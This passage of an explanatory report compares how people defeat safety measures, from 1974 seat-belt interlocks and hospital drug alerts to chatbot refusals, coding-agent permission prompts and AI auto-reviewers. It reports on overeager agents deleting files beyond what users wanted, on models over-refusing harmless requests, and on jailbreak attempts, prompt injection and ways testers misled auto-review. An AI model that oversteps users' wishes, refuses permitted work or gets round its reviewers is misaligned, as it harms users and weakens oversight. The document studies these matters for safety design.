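| Light and buzzer for 4–8 seconds | 33% | 4% | 4% |
| None | 24% | – | – |

More drivers wore belts in cars that would start without a fastened belt than in cars with an interlock. A likely reason is that people who were angry about the interlock disabled the whole system. By the time of the interview, 36% of the cars delivered with an interlock had no warning left, not even the buzzer.

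Owners did not receive these systems at random, and they may have misremembered which one they had. But roadside observers had seen 886 of the same drivers, and their counts put the systems in the same order: 65%, 50%, 44% and 31%. In their counts, the interlock led the short reminder by only six points. The results suggest that a persistent reminder can work at least as well as an interlock, though it would take a randomised comparison to establish this.

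For decades NHTSA could not require such a reminder. In 2004 the Transportation Research Board asked Congress to lift the restriction. After the 2012 act, NHTSA issued a rule that revised the warnings for front seats and required them for rear seats too.

Interlocks also returned in a milder form. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a system that General Motors offered on some 2015 cars for company fleets. The engine starts normally, but for 30 seconds the driver can't shift into gear unless the people in front have fastened their belts. This is closer to a soft stop, and it removes one of the 1974 motives for defeating the interlock, since anyone can warm up the engine. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, compared the system with an improved reminder among people who did not always wear a belt. It concluded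 that such interlocks can increase belt use, but six of the 16 people who drove with the device found a way round it. Regulators have stayed cautious. In 2013 NHTSA turned down BMW's request to use an interlock to meet some safety requirements, saying that it needed more research on whether the devices worked.

### Annoyance or politics

One explanation for the interlock's failure is that it annoyed people. A third of drivers had defeated it, and 59% had an unfavourable impression of it. Belt use in 1974 cars fell from 76% to 51% before President Ford signed the repeal, so the repeal can't explain that fall. Fewer people disabled the continuous buzzer, which still let them drive, and this is consistent with the same explanation.

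The other reading is that the interlock worked and politicians abolished it. When Congress acted, people in 1974 cars were still almost twice as likely to wear a belt as people in 1973 cars, and more than half of drivers had neither defeated nor fooled the interlock. Of the drivers who had not worn belts in an older car, 52% said they wore one in their 1974 car. According to an opinion piece in The Detroit Bureau, a motoring news site, abandoning the interlock led to about 175,000 unnecessary deaths over 35 years. That estimate is much too confident because it assumes the interlock would have stayed effective, and more than half of the people in 1974 cars were unbelted by June 1975.

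The first reading better explains why drivers defeated the interlock, and the second explains why Congress repealed it. Even among drivers who obeyed it and usually wore both belts, 41% had an unfavourable impression of it. In a factory, such people would have grumbled and carried on, but car owners could write to Congress, much as users who objected to Claude Fable 5's blocks in 2026 could complain to the company that set them.

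Ford's argument about intrusion is a weaker explanation, since so few of the people who disabled the interlock mentioned principle. Americans also later accepted considerable compulsion to wear seat belts. States began passing laws in the 1980s that fined people for not wearing them, and by the early 2000s about 75% of people in front seats were belted. The Transportation Research Board attributes most of the 1990s gains to stronger laws and publicised enforcement. Unlike the interlock, these fines did not stop people from moving an car out of the garage unbelted or require them to buckle a belt around their groceries.

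## Hospital drug alerts: a randomised trial of a hard stop

Researchers who studied the 1974 seat-belt interlock had to compare drivers of new cars with drivers of older ones, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Hospital software allows a fairer comparison because it can block an order from one doctor and let the same order through from another. In 2006, researchers in Philadelphia began a randomised trial of a hard stop that blocked orders for a dangerous pair of drugs. The stop changed what doctors ordered, but an ethics board ended the trial early because four patients had gone without drugs they needed.

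### How prescribing software warns doctors

In many hospitals, doctors order drugs on a computer. The software compares each order with the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. Many alerts concern drug interactions, in which one drug makes another more dangerous or less effective.

Here a soft stop is a warning the doctor can dismiss, sometimes after choosing a reason from a list, and a hard stop blocks the order. Penn Medicine, which runs the Philadelphia hospitals, also describes a "nearly hard stop" that blocks the order unless the doctor uses a deliberately inconvenient method to certify that the patient needs both drugs.

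### How often doctors override alerts

Doctors override most drug alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) found that doctors at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs over three years.

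Many of these overrides are sensible. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. In most of them, pharmacists or doctors compared the reason for an override with guidelines and the patient's records. In every study that reported allergy alerts separately, they judged at least 83% of those overrides appropriate. For drug interaction alerts, the share ranged from 0% in one study to 84% in another.

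Part of this spread probably exists because each research team wrote its own criteria, so two teams could judge the same override differently. The hospitals' alerts also differed, and a hospital that warns about trivial interactions will have more justified overrides than one that warns only about serious ones.

Even when most overrides are justified, many can still be mistakes. According to the German review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, intensive-care doctors override about 90% of interaction alerts, and about 84% of these overrides seem appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, doctors therefore make about 76 justified overrides and 14 unjustified ones, and accept about ten.

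### Alert fatigue and reasoned override

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue. People receive so many alerts, or so many irrelevant ones, that they dismiss them without considering whether they apply, much as operators do during an alarm flood at a chemical plant. In a reasoned override, by contrast, the doctor reads the alert and decides that the patient should have the drug anyway.

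The override rate can't distinguish the two. Suppose that ten out of 100 alerts ought to change the prescription. One doctor reads them all, accepts those ten and overrides the other 90. Another has stopped reading and accepts ten at random. Both override 90%, but the second doctor will on average accept only one of the ten important alerts. (Approval rates for the permission prompts that AI agents show their users are ambiguous in the same way.)

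Researchers have often ignored this difference. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews said how it measured alert fatigue, and that one used the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue is more likely where doctors override every type of alert at a similar rate. In one study they discuss, interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate, which suggests that doctors were underestimating these alerts. The remedy would then be to explain the danger more clearly. Cutting the number of alerts might do little, and could remove some that matter.

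Some evidence suggests that clinicians do tire of alerts. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. But patients who trigger many alerts often take many drugs, perhaps without trouble for years, so their doctors may also have better reasons to override the alerts.

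The reasons doctors enter for overriding alerts are not much help. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The doctors' most common reason was that they would monitor the patient, which may be a genuine plan or merely the quickest option to click. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may also override an alert and then act on it, by stopping one of the drugs or ordering a heart tracing.

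Ray and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts, then looking for a significant, lasting fall in that rate. This would take much more work than counting clicks, because someone would have to judge the responses.

### The Philadelphia trial

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led the trial, considered this one of the very few drug interactions that researchers had shown to matter. Strom and Schinnar (2011) explain in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* that pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who prescribed both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together.

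The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them resident doctors, to a nearly hard stop or to the existing phone calls. If clinicians in the hard-stop group ordered one of the drugs for a patient who was taking the other, they saw a warning that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy, but the only way to override it on screen was to state that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. Clinicians used the on-screen override seven times.

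The researchers counted the orders in the control group that would have triggered the alert. They defined the desired response in both groups as not reordering the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Phone call from pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians whose orders met the alert's conditions | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts (control group: alerts that would have appeared) | 194 | 148 |
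| Desired response | 57% | 13.5% |

Clinicians reordered the drug after 43% of alerts with the hard stop and 86.5% of alerts without it, so the stop cut reordering by about half. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the hard stop were 88% less likely to reorder the drug, after adjusting for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person. That figure is a reduction in the odds, which makes the effect sound larger than it was.

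The ten-minute limit may have favoured the hard stop. If a clinician in the control group cancelled an order after a pharmacist phoned half an hour later, the cancellation would not have counted. The results are therefore better evidence about clinicians' immediate reactions than about how many patients took both drugs.

The effect also faded after the first three months, as clinicians less often responded the way the researchers wanted, although the two groups still differed at the end. This resembles the decline in belt use among drivers of 1974 cars, but the trial was too short to show whether the effect would have levelled off.

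The ethics board was at first so sure the hard stop would work that it questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical. It approved the trial with a plan to check every month for unintended consequences, and the researchers found four in the hard-stop group. One patient received the antibiotic three days late. A critically ill patient who should have had it to prevent infection was not prescribed it. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three. The board ended the trial after six of the planned seven months.

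The delays exposed patients to a risk, but accounts differ on whether anyone was harmed. The researchers found no infection or blood clot in the patients' records that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine said that none of the four was harmed. However, Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people".

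### When a correct stop delays treatment

In these four stops, the software had correctly detected a drug combination that makes bleeding more likely, unlike the nuisance trips that a slammed door causes on a lathe. But a stopped lathe is safe, whereas a patient who goes without an antibiotic or warfarin may develop an infection or a clot.

The threshold for blocking should therefore be higher than if a stop only took up time. If three days without an antibiotic were a tenth as bad as a serious bleed, blocking would be worthwhile only if the chance of a bleed were above about 9%.

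Strom and Schinnar do not explain why the option to phone the pharmacy did not prevent the delays. The wording of the alert may have contributed. It gave instructions for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, but for patients already taking the antibiotic who needed warfarin, its only instruction was to stop the antibiotic. A clinician who believed that such a patient needed both drugs might have concluded that the hospital did not allow the combination. A busy resident might also have meant to phone later and forgotten. If so, the hospital could have had a pharmacist follow up every blocked order still unresolved after an hour or so.

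Because the researchers assigned clinicians at random, the large difference in reordering is almost certainly due to the stop. The evidence that the stop caused the delays is weaker, because it depends on the researchers' case-by-case judgement that the stop had probably or definitely caused them. Four cases among 52 patients, or about one in 13, is a high rate for a safety measure, but four cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

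The trial also can't show whether the stop did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that finding out would require checking how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. After the trial, the hospitals relied on phone calls from pharmacists. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs. Strom said this was sometimes justified, for instance in people with HIV.

Other alerts have had similar side effects. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, nearly all of which reported better prescribing. But it also mentions a hospital alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery, after which surgical wound infections became more common.

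### Nurses' workarounds to barcode checks

Many hospitals also check drugs at the bedside. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans the barcodes on its package and the patient's wristband, and the computer compares them with the order. If they don't match, an alert appears. The nurse can correct the mistake, or override the alert and record a reason.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied barcode checks at five American hospitals for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). They watched and interviewed nurses, attended staff meetings and analysed override logs, and found 15 types of workaround. In seven, nurses left out a step, such as scanning the wristband. In one, they recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. The other seven involved unauthorised steps. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes and clipboards or wore them on their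 sleeves, scanned one package several times instead of scanning each one, and prepared drugs for several patients at once.

The researchers found 31 probable causes, and many had little to do with the nurses' attitudes. Batteries died, wireless connections failed, and some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some drug barcodes were hidden under a label reminding nurses to scan the barcode. Nurses were also short of time, and some relied so much on the scanner that they stopped reading the drug's name.

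In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the drug check for 10.3% of about 308,000 drug administrations and the patient check in 4.2% of about 142,000 cases. The recorded reason for more than 90% of the drug overrides was that the barcode was missing, damaged or would not scan.

Koppel and colleagues caution that these percentages do not measure how common workarounds are. When a nurse scans a wristband copy kept on a doorframe, the computer logs a successful check, not an override. The logs therefore show much more about people who record a reason and continue, which is an ordinary use of a soft stop, than about people who defeat the safeguard by scanning a copy.

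The checks were still useful. Over a year, nurses at the same four hospitals apparently responded to 23,828 mismatch alerts by switching to a different drug or patient instead of overriding the alert. That is nearly four for every 1,000 checks.

### Workarounds that begin as care

A nurse may have to give an intravenous drug to a sleeping patient whose wristband is under the blankets. The nurse can give it through the existing drip without waking the patient, but scanning the wristband could wake them. The nurse recognises the patient and skips the scan, or scans a copy of the barcode on the doorframe. On most nights this does no harm and the patient sleeps better. But if two patients have swapped beds since the previous shift, the nurse may give the drug to the wrong person without any warning. Koppel and colleagues also found that some staff muted the scanner's alarms to avoid disturbing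 patients, so they could not hear a warning even when they did scan.

Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *"I know I shouldn't but …" the inevitable tension of using workarounds*, describe another example from two Australian hospitals. Nurses there were supposed to wheel a computer to the bedside and follow the patient's electronic drug record. When a patient had an antibiotic-resistant infection, they often left the computer at the door to avoid carrying the bacteria to other patients. They then couldn't see the record while giving the drug, so some wrote the drug's name on paper or memorised the order, and sometimes a colleague read it aloud from the doorway.

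The nurses knew that they were reducing the risk of infection but raising the risk of a drug error. Ordering them to follow the rule would do the opposite. A cheap screen that stayed in the isolation room could reduce both risks, as a setup mode on a milling machine lets the setter see the tool without defeating the door switch.

Staff also had motives other than concern for patients. At one of the Australian hospitals, an alert for overdue drugs appeared next to the patient's name, where colleagues could see it, and nurses took it as a sign that they had failed, while at the other hospital the alert was visible only in the patient's own record and nurses generally saw it as a reminder. Some nurses marked overdue drugs as "delayed" to make the alert disappear.

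### Fewer and better-targeted alerts

If doctors override alerts because most are irrelevant, hospitals could remove those, but override rates have stayed high even in hospitals that cut the number of alerts considerably. The override rate is also a poor measure of success, because it can fall without doctors accepting any more alerts. Suppose doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removes 500 of those 900. The rate falls from 90% to 80%, but doctors still accept only 100 alerts.

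A better test is whether patients receive fewer dangerous drug combinations. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that measured this. Nine Dutch intensive-care units switched, at different times and in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk interactions. Among 9,887 patients, the average number of high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations fell from 35.6 before the switch to 26.2 after it. After adjusting for differences between units and patients, the researchers estimated a 12% reduction, with a plausible range of 5% to 18%.

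This trial is the best evidence so far that well-targeted alerts change treatment. It is weaker evidence for removing alerts, because only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. The other four went from no alerts to a few, so some of the improvement may have come from adding useful warnings. The main outcome was which drug combinations patients received, and the trial does not establish whether doctors overrode a smaller share of the alerts.

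It is also uncertain how much interaction alerts protect patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable controlled studies, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimate is compatible with anything from a 44% reduction in the odds of such harm to a 34% increase.

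## How people respond when an AI system refuses or asks permission

Researchers can check a patient's records to judge whether a doctor had a good reason to override a drug alert, but there is usually no record of why somebody reworded a request that a chatbot had refused. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed people who do this, and have tested how users react to different kinds of refusal. Counts are more reliable for coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on a user's computer, because many of them ask permission before a risky step and their developers can count the answers.

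### Who tries to get round a refusal

In the summer of 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About 42% of those who answered a question about refusals said a chatbot had refused them something. Of the 338 people who then said whether they had tried to get the refused answer anyway, 231 (about two-thirds) had. Those 231 were 28% of everyone who answered the question about refusals.

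The survey listed three reasons for trying, and people could choose more than one. About half of the 231 chose each one: 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. Two people added their own reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other was sure the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

These two had much the same motive as a machine setter who defeats a door switch to see the tool, since the safeguard was blocking legitimate work. It isn't clear how many of the others had that motive. The 120 people who wanted specific information probably include many with harmless tasks, but someone who wanted instructions for a crime could have ticked the same box. The paper's counts of people with only one motive also don't add up, so it can't show how many wanted only the information.

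In their survey, Grosse and Ebert counted any attempt to get a refused answer, including simple clarifications of the kind Anthropic recommends to blocked users. Both doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this behaviour, and suggest that people are exploring a new technology.

Curiosity was also the main theme of interviews conducted in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) spoke to 28 people who had been getting language models to misbehave and sharing the results online. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about the harm these models could do and wanted to expose their weaknesses, and many mentioned the attention that a good example got on social media. Refusals are part of the attraction for people like these, so they would still have a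 motive even if a developer removed every needless refusal.

Some of the interviewees tested models for a living, and one was doing it in the hope of being hired. Hobby and job often overlap. A well-known jailbreaker told VentureBeat, in *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, that they did contract work, including some paid testing. A tester who has the developer's permission isn't defeating a safeguard in the sense used for factories, but a stranger who typed the same words would be attacking the model.

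There is almost no direct evidence about people who intend harm. The British survey did not list malice as a possible reason. Inie and colleagues recruited people who published their jailbreaks openly, and acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. A bigger survey might not help much. If one regular user in 10,000 intended serious harm, a random sample of 906 would have a 91% chance of including none, even if everybody answered honestly.

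Records of real conversations don't depend on what people will admit, but they don't reveal motives either. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, collected 2.2 million conversations and classed about 5% as jailbreaks or failed attempts. They considered intent too difficult to measure, so they relied on whether software rated the user's language as toxic. This test could count a furious complaint about a late parcel and miss a polite request for help with a poison. The collection also included conversations from two hacking events, where people were supposed to attack the models. The 5% is therefore not an estimate of how many users attempt jailbreaks, let alone how many mean harm.

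So the data show roughly how often British users gave each reason in 2024, but not what share of users were malicious or what share had harmless tasks. Without those shares, nobody can calculate how many attempts would stop if models refused fewer harmless requests.

### Denial, explanation, redirection and partial help

A developer can also change how a model refuses. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Wester and colleagues found in 2024 that people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than refusals that offered information or an alternative.

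Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let Them Down Easy!*, where 480 American participants rated a total of 3,840 exchanges. Each exchange began with a request that looked harmless, such as one for classic jokes, and a motive for the participant to imagine. For the jokes, the motive might be to compile a light-hearted coffee-table book or to offend people. Participants then read one of five kinds of reply and used seven-point scales to rate its helpfulness, their satisfaction and frustration, and their willingness to use the system again, among other measures.

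| Reply | What it contained | How participants reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Full help | A complete answer | Best |
| Partial help | General information without usable details, and no open refusal | Less than half the loss of satisfaction that a denial caused |
| Explanation | A refusal with a reason | Between partial help and denial, with an advantage in transparency |
| Redirection | A refusal and a safer related topic | Between partial help and denial |
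| Outright denial | A refusal with no reason | Worst |

The ratings depended most on whether participants got the reply they had expected. The imagined motive made little difference overall. Participants also preferred full help when they were playing someone with bad intentions, so developers can't use ratings like these to decide which requests to refuse, only to choose among replies that are equally safe.

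Users who get partial help may not realise that the model has withheld anything, because the reply, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is deliberately vague and appears cooperative. The ratings may not capture this drawback. A nurse who asks about the toxic dose of a drug could mistake a vague answer for the best one available. An open refusal is more annoying, but the nurse would at least know to look elsewhere. A developer could have the model give the general information and state plainly what is missing, though the experiment did not test that combination.

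Explaining a refusal helps someone with a harmless request clear up a misunderstanding, but an attacker may also use the explanation to learn what to disguise.

The experiment did not measure what users do after a refusal. Each exchange ended with a single prepared reply, so participants could not rephrase the request, leave or switch to another model. They also did not rate their trust in the system, and their ratings of its transparency and their willingness to use it again are only rough substitutes. Finally, participants only imagined needing the answer, and someone whose work depends on it might be less easily placated by a polite explanation.

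One reply may be too short a test. Tang and colleagues, whose 2026 research is mentioned in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied people who use chatbots for mental health support and found that a refusal can become part of a continuing relationship with the system. Someone who has been confiding in a chatbot for weeks may react to a refusal quite differently from someone who first encounters one in a survey.

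### How often users approve an agent's actions

A permission prompt is a soft stop. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent finds the faulty file, then needs to edit it, install a missing package and run some tests. When Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) appeared, its agent Claude Code could read files freely but needed permission to change anything or run most commands. The programmer might see several prompts in a few minutes, each with an approval button.

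Unlike a refusal, a permission prompt leaves the decision to the user, and it mainly protects the user's own files and systems. Users override it with a click, so overrides are much easier to count than jailbreaks.

People approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. Anthropic thinks this means many people are approving by reflex but, as with drug alerts, a high rate doesn't prove it. An AI reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved about 99% when OpenAI gave it the same sort of decision.

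Users are more selective when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, and they reject 39% of these plans. They may find a plan easier to judge than a line of code, or the plans may have more problems.

To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once per session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

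The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own work might do better. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss and is consistent with people getting tired of the prompts. Some of it could have another cause, such as the fastest clickers also seeing the most prompts.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that they had become less careful over time, that they clicked through familiar prompts, and that they sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. This time pressure resembles the production pressure that German operators reported.

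Permission prompts can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt had not given the user enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a prompt might show a short command that runs a program, but not what the program will do to the user's files. Reading the prompt more carefully would not supply the missing fact, just as more care would not have told the operator at Illiopolis the pressure when he stood at a valve with no pressure reading.

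Approving without reading may also partly reflect a change in how people supervise. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. New users let the agent run without any prompts in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Watching the agent and stepping in can reasonably replace approving each step if the user notices the mistake before it does damage.

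### Settings that skip the prompts

Many users turn permission prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them all. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which in practice allows nearly anything. Anthropic says the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

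Other products have similar settings. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes modes in GitHub's Copilot and in Cursor, a code editor, that skip every approval. Users call this "YOLO mode", after "you only live once". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of staff at OpenAI had given blanket approval to commands beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed the agent to start a second copy of itself with no checks.

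Developers provide the modes that let an agent act without asking, so using one is not defeat in the strict sense unless an employer has forbidden it. It also differs a good deal from an authorised bypass in a chemical plant, because it often has no time limit and nothing has to replace the missing check. Of the 290 reports about users' files, 80 involved people who had turned on such a mode. They had accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of permission prompts in a session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how risky the mode is on an average day.

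Developers have drawn the same conclusion from this as the German researchers did from defeated guards. In describing a related tool that checks code for mistakes, OpenAI writes that users will bypass a system if it is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome". The company deliberately let the tool miss a few more mistakes so that it would raise fewer false alarms.

### Sandboxes and automatic checks

One replacement for permission prompts is a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can change files in the project folder without asking, but can't change files elsewhere or use the internet unless the user allows it. The effect is much like that of a milling machine's setup mode.

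A sandbox has to be set up correctly, and it obstructs tasks that need the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore added a second AI system that reviews risky actions instead of the user. Anthropic calls this auto mode, and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

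OpenAI's version, Auto-review, works alongside a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from inside the company in which an agent takes 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and need no approval. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects seven. The agent finds another way to continue after four of the rejections, so a person has to answer only three questions instead of 720.

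The table gives the developers' figures for each replacement, including the longer working periods in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. In an "overeager" action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user wanted, for example by deleting files that seemed to be in the way.

| Replacement | Effect on interruptions | Errors that remained in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sandbox | 84% fewer prompts | No rate given |
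| Auto mode, first version | No figure given | Missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones |
| Auto mode, as the default | Nine times longer between interruptions | Missed 11% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | About 200 times fewer stops | Missed 9.7% of invented overeager actions |

The error rates come from different tests, so they don't show which reviewer is best or whether auto mode improved.

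The first version of auto mode also illustrates the trade-off between missed dangers and needless blocks. Its fast check blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. When Anthropic added a slower check to reconsider everything the fast one had flagged, needless blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the system had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate test in which automatic reviewers similarly missed some actions that went too far when the user's instructions were ambiguous.

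Even so, the reviewer did far better than the paid testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it had missed, so using both would have blocked only 943. Anthropic had said that someone who reviewed every action carefully might be worse off with the first version, and the company still recommends human review for important changes to live systems. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

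Data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when its models had no reviewer, so the test is stronger evidence that the models resist these attacks than that auto mode adds protection. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as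 a guarantee.

Users also have little control over these reviewers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) looked at five commercial agents and found that an automatic reviewer was often the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users had few or no options for changing how it decides. A reviewer that needlessly blocks someone's work could therefore give them a new reason to switch it off.

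It is still unclear whether fewer prompts have led fewer people to skip the checks. Anthropic's figure of a quarter of sessions dates from before auto mode became the default, although users could already choose it. Inside OpenAI, Auto-review soon accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app, but the company doesn't say how many of those users had previously worked with no checks. Counting sessions in the skip-everything mode before and after the default changed would help test whether removing people's motive for bypassing a safeguard protects it.

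### From a wrongful refusal to a jailbreak

No published study appears to have tracked whether users who are wrongly refused later attempt a jailbreak. In the British survey, only people who had already met a refusal were asked about overriding, so there is no comparison group. The order of events is also uncertain, because people who enjoy testing a chatbot's limits will provoke more refusals. Refusals and jailbreak attempts would therefore go together even if refusals never led to jailbreak attempts. Complaints about Claude Fable 5's blocks in 2026 are evidence of frustration, but they don't record what those users did next.

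A developer could run the study when it next relaxes a classifier that has been blocking harmless requests. It would make the change first for a random half of the accounts, then compare the two groups over several months. The study would mainly test whether users who kept meeting the old blocks made more jailbreak attempts, especially on subjects unrelated to the blocked requests. If 1% of one group and 1.2% of the other made an attempt, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 43,000 accounts in each group, a small number for a company with millions of users.

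The developer's records would still miss people who left for a competitor or downloaded a model with its refusals removed. To find them, the researchers would have to survey both groups, including those who had closed their accounts.

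## Classifiers and safe completions: the measured cost of resisting jailbreaks

Needless refusals waste people's time, though nobody has shown that they turn ordinary users into jailbreakers. Developers have looked for ways to reduce these refusals without letting more harmful answers through. OpenAI has trained its models to leave out the dangerous part of an answer instead of refusing the whole request, and Anthropic has built more accurate classifiers around its models. Both companies have published test results that give a rough idea of how much these methods inconvenience harmless users and how much harder they make jailbreaking.

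### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look harmful, and the over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that a model refuses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. A model that has learned to react to the word "kill" may refuse it.

A model's over-refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a scale on which a second model grades each reply from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation, with a partial answer scoring 2. If a model gave 90 full answers, seven partial answers and three refusals to 100 harmless prompts, its over-refusal rate would be 10% if partial answers counted as refusals and 3% if they didn't.

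The choice of prompts matters even more. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), some models that accept audio refused almost half of the harmless queries, but they refused fewer when also given a written description of the background. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models on text, and OpenAI tested its own models on biology.

| Model | Harmless prompts in the test | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
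| Qwen3-Omni | Audio queries that seem harmful | 48.8% |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | Audio queries that seem harmful | 45.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Biology | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Biology | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Text, including sensitive social topics | 0.26% |

We can't rank the models by these rates, because each test used different prompts. Comparisons within one company are more informative. OpenAI found that Astra generally refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. In biology, it refused about twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, but far fewer than the older GPT-5.5, which refused 8.3%. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than the previous Sonnet, but Anthropic also found more over-refusal in the same tests.

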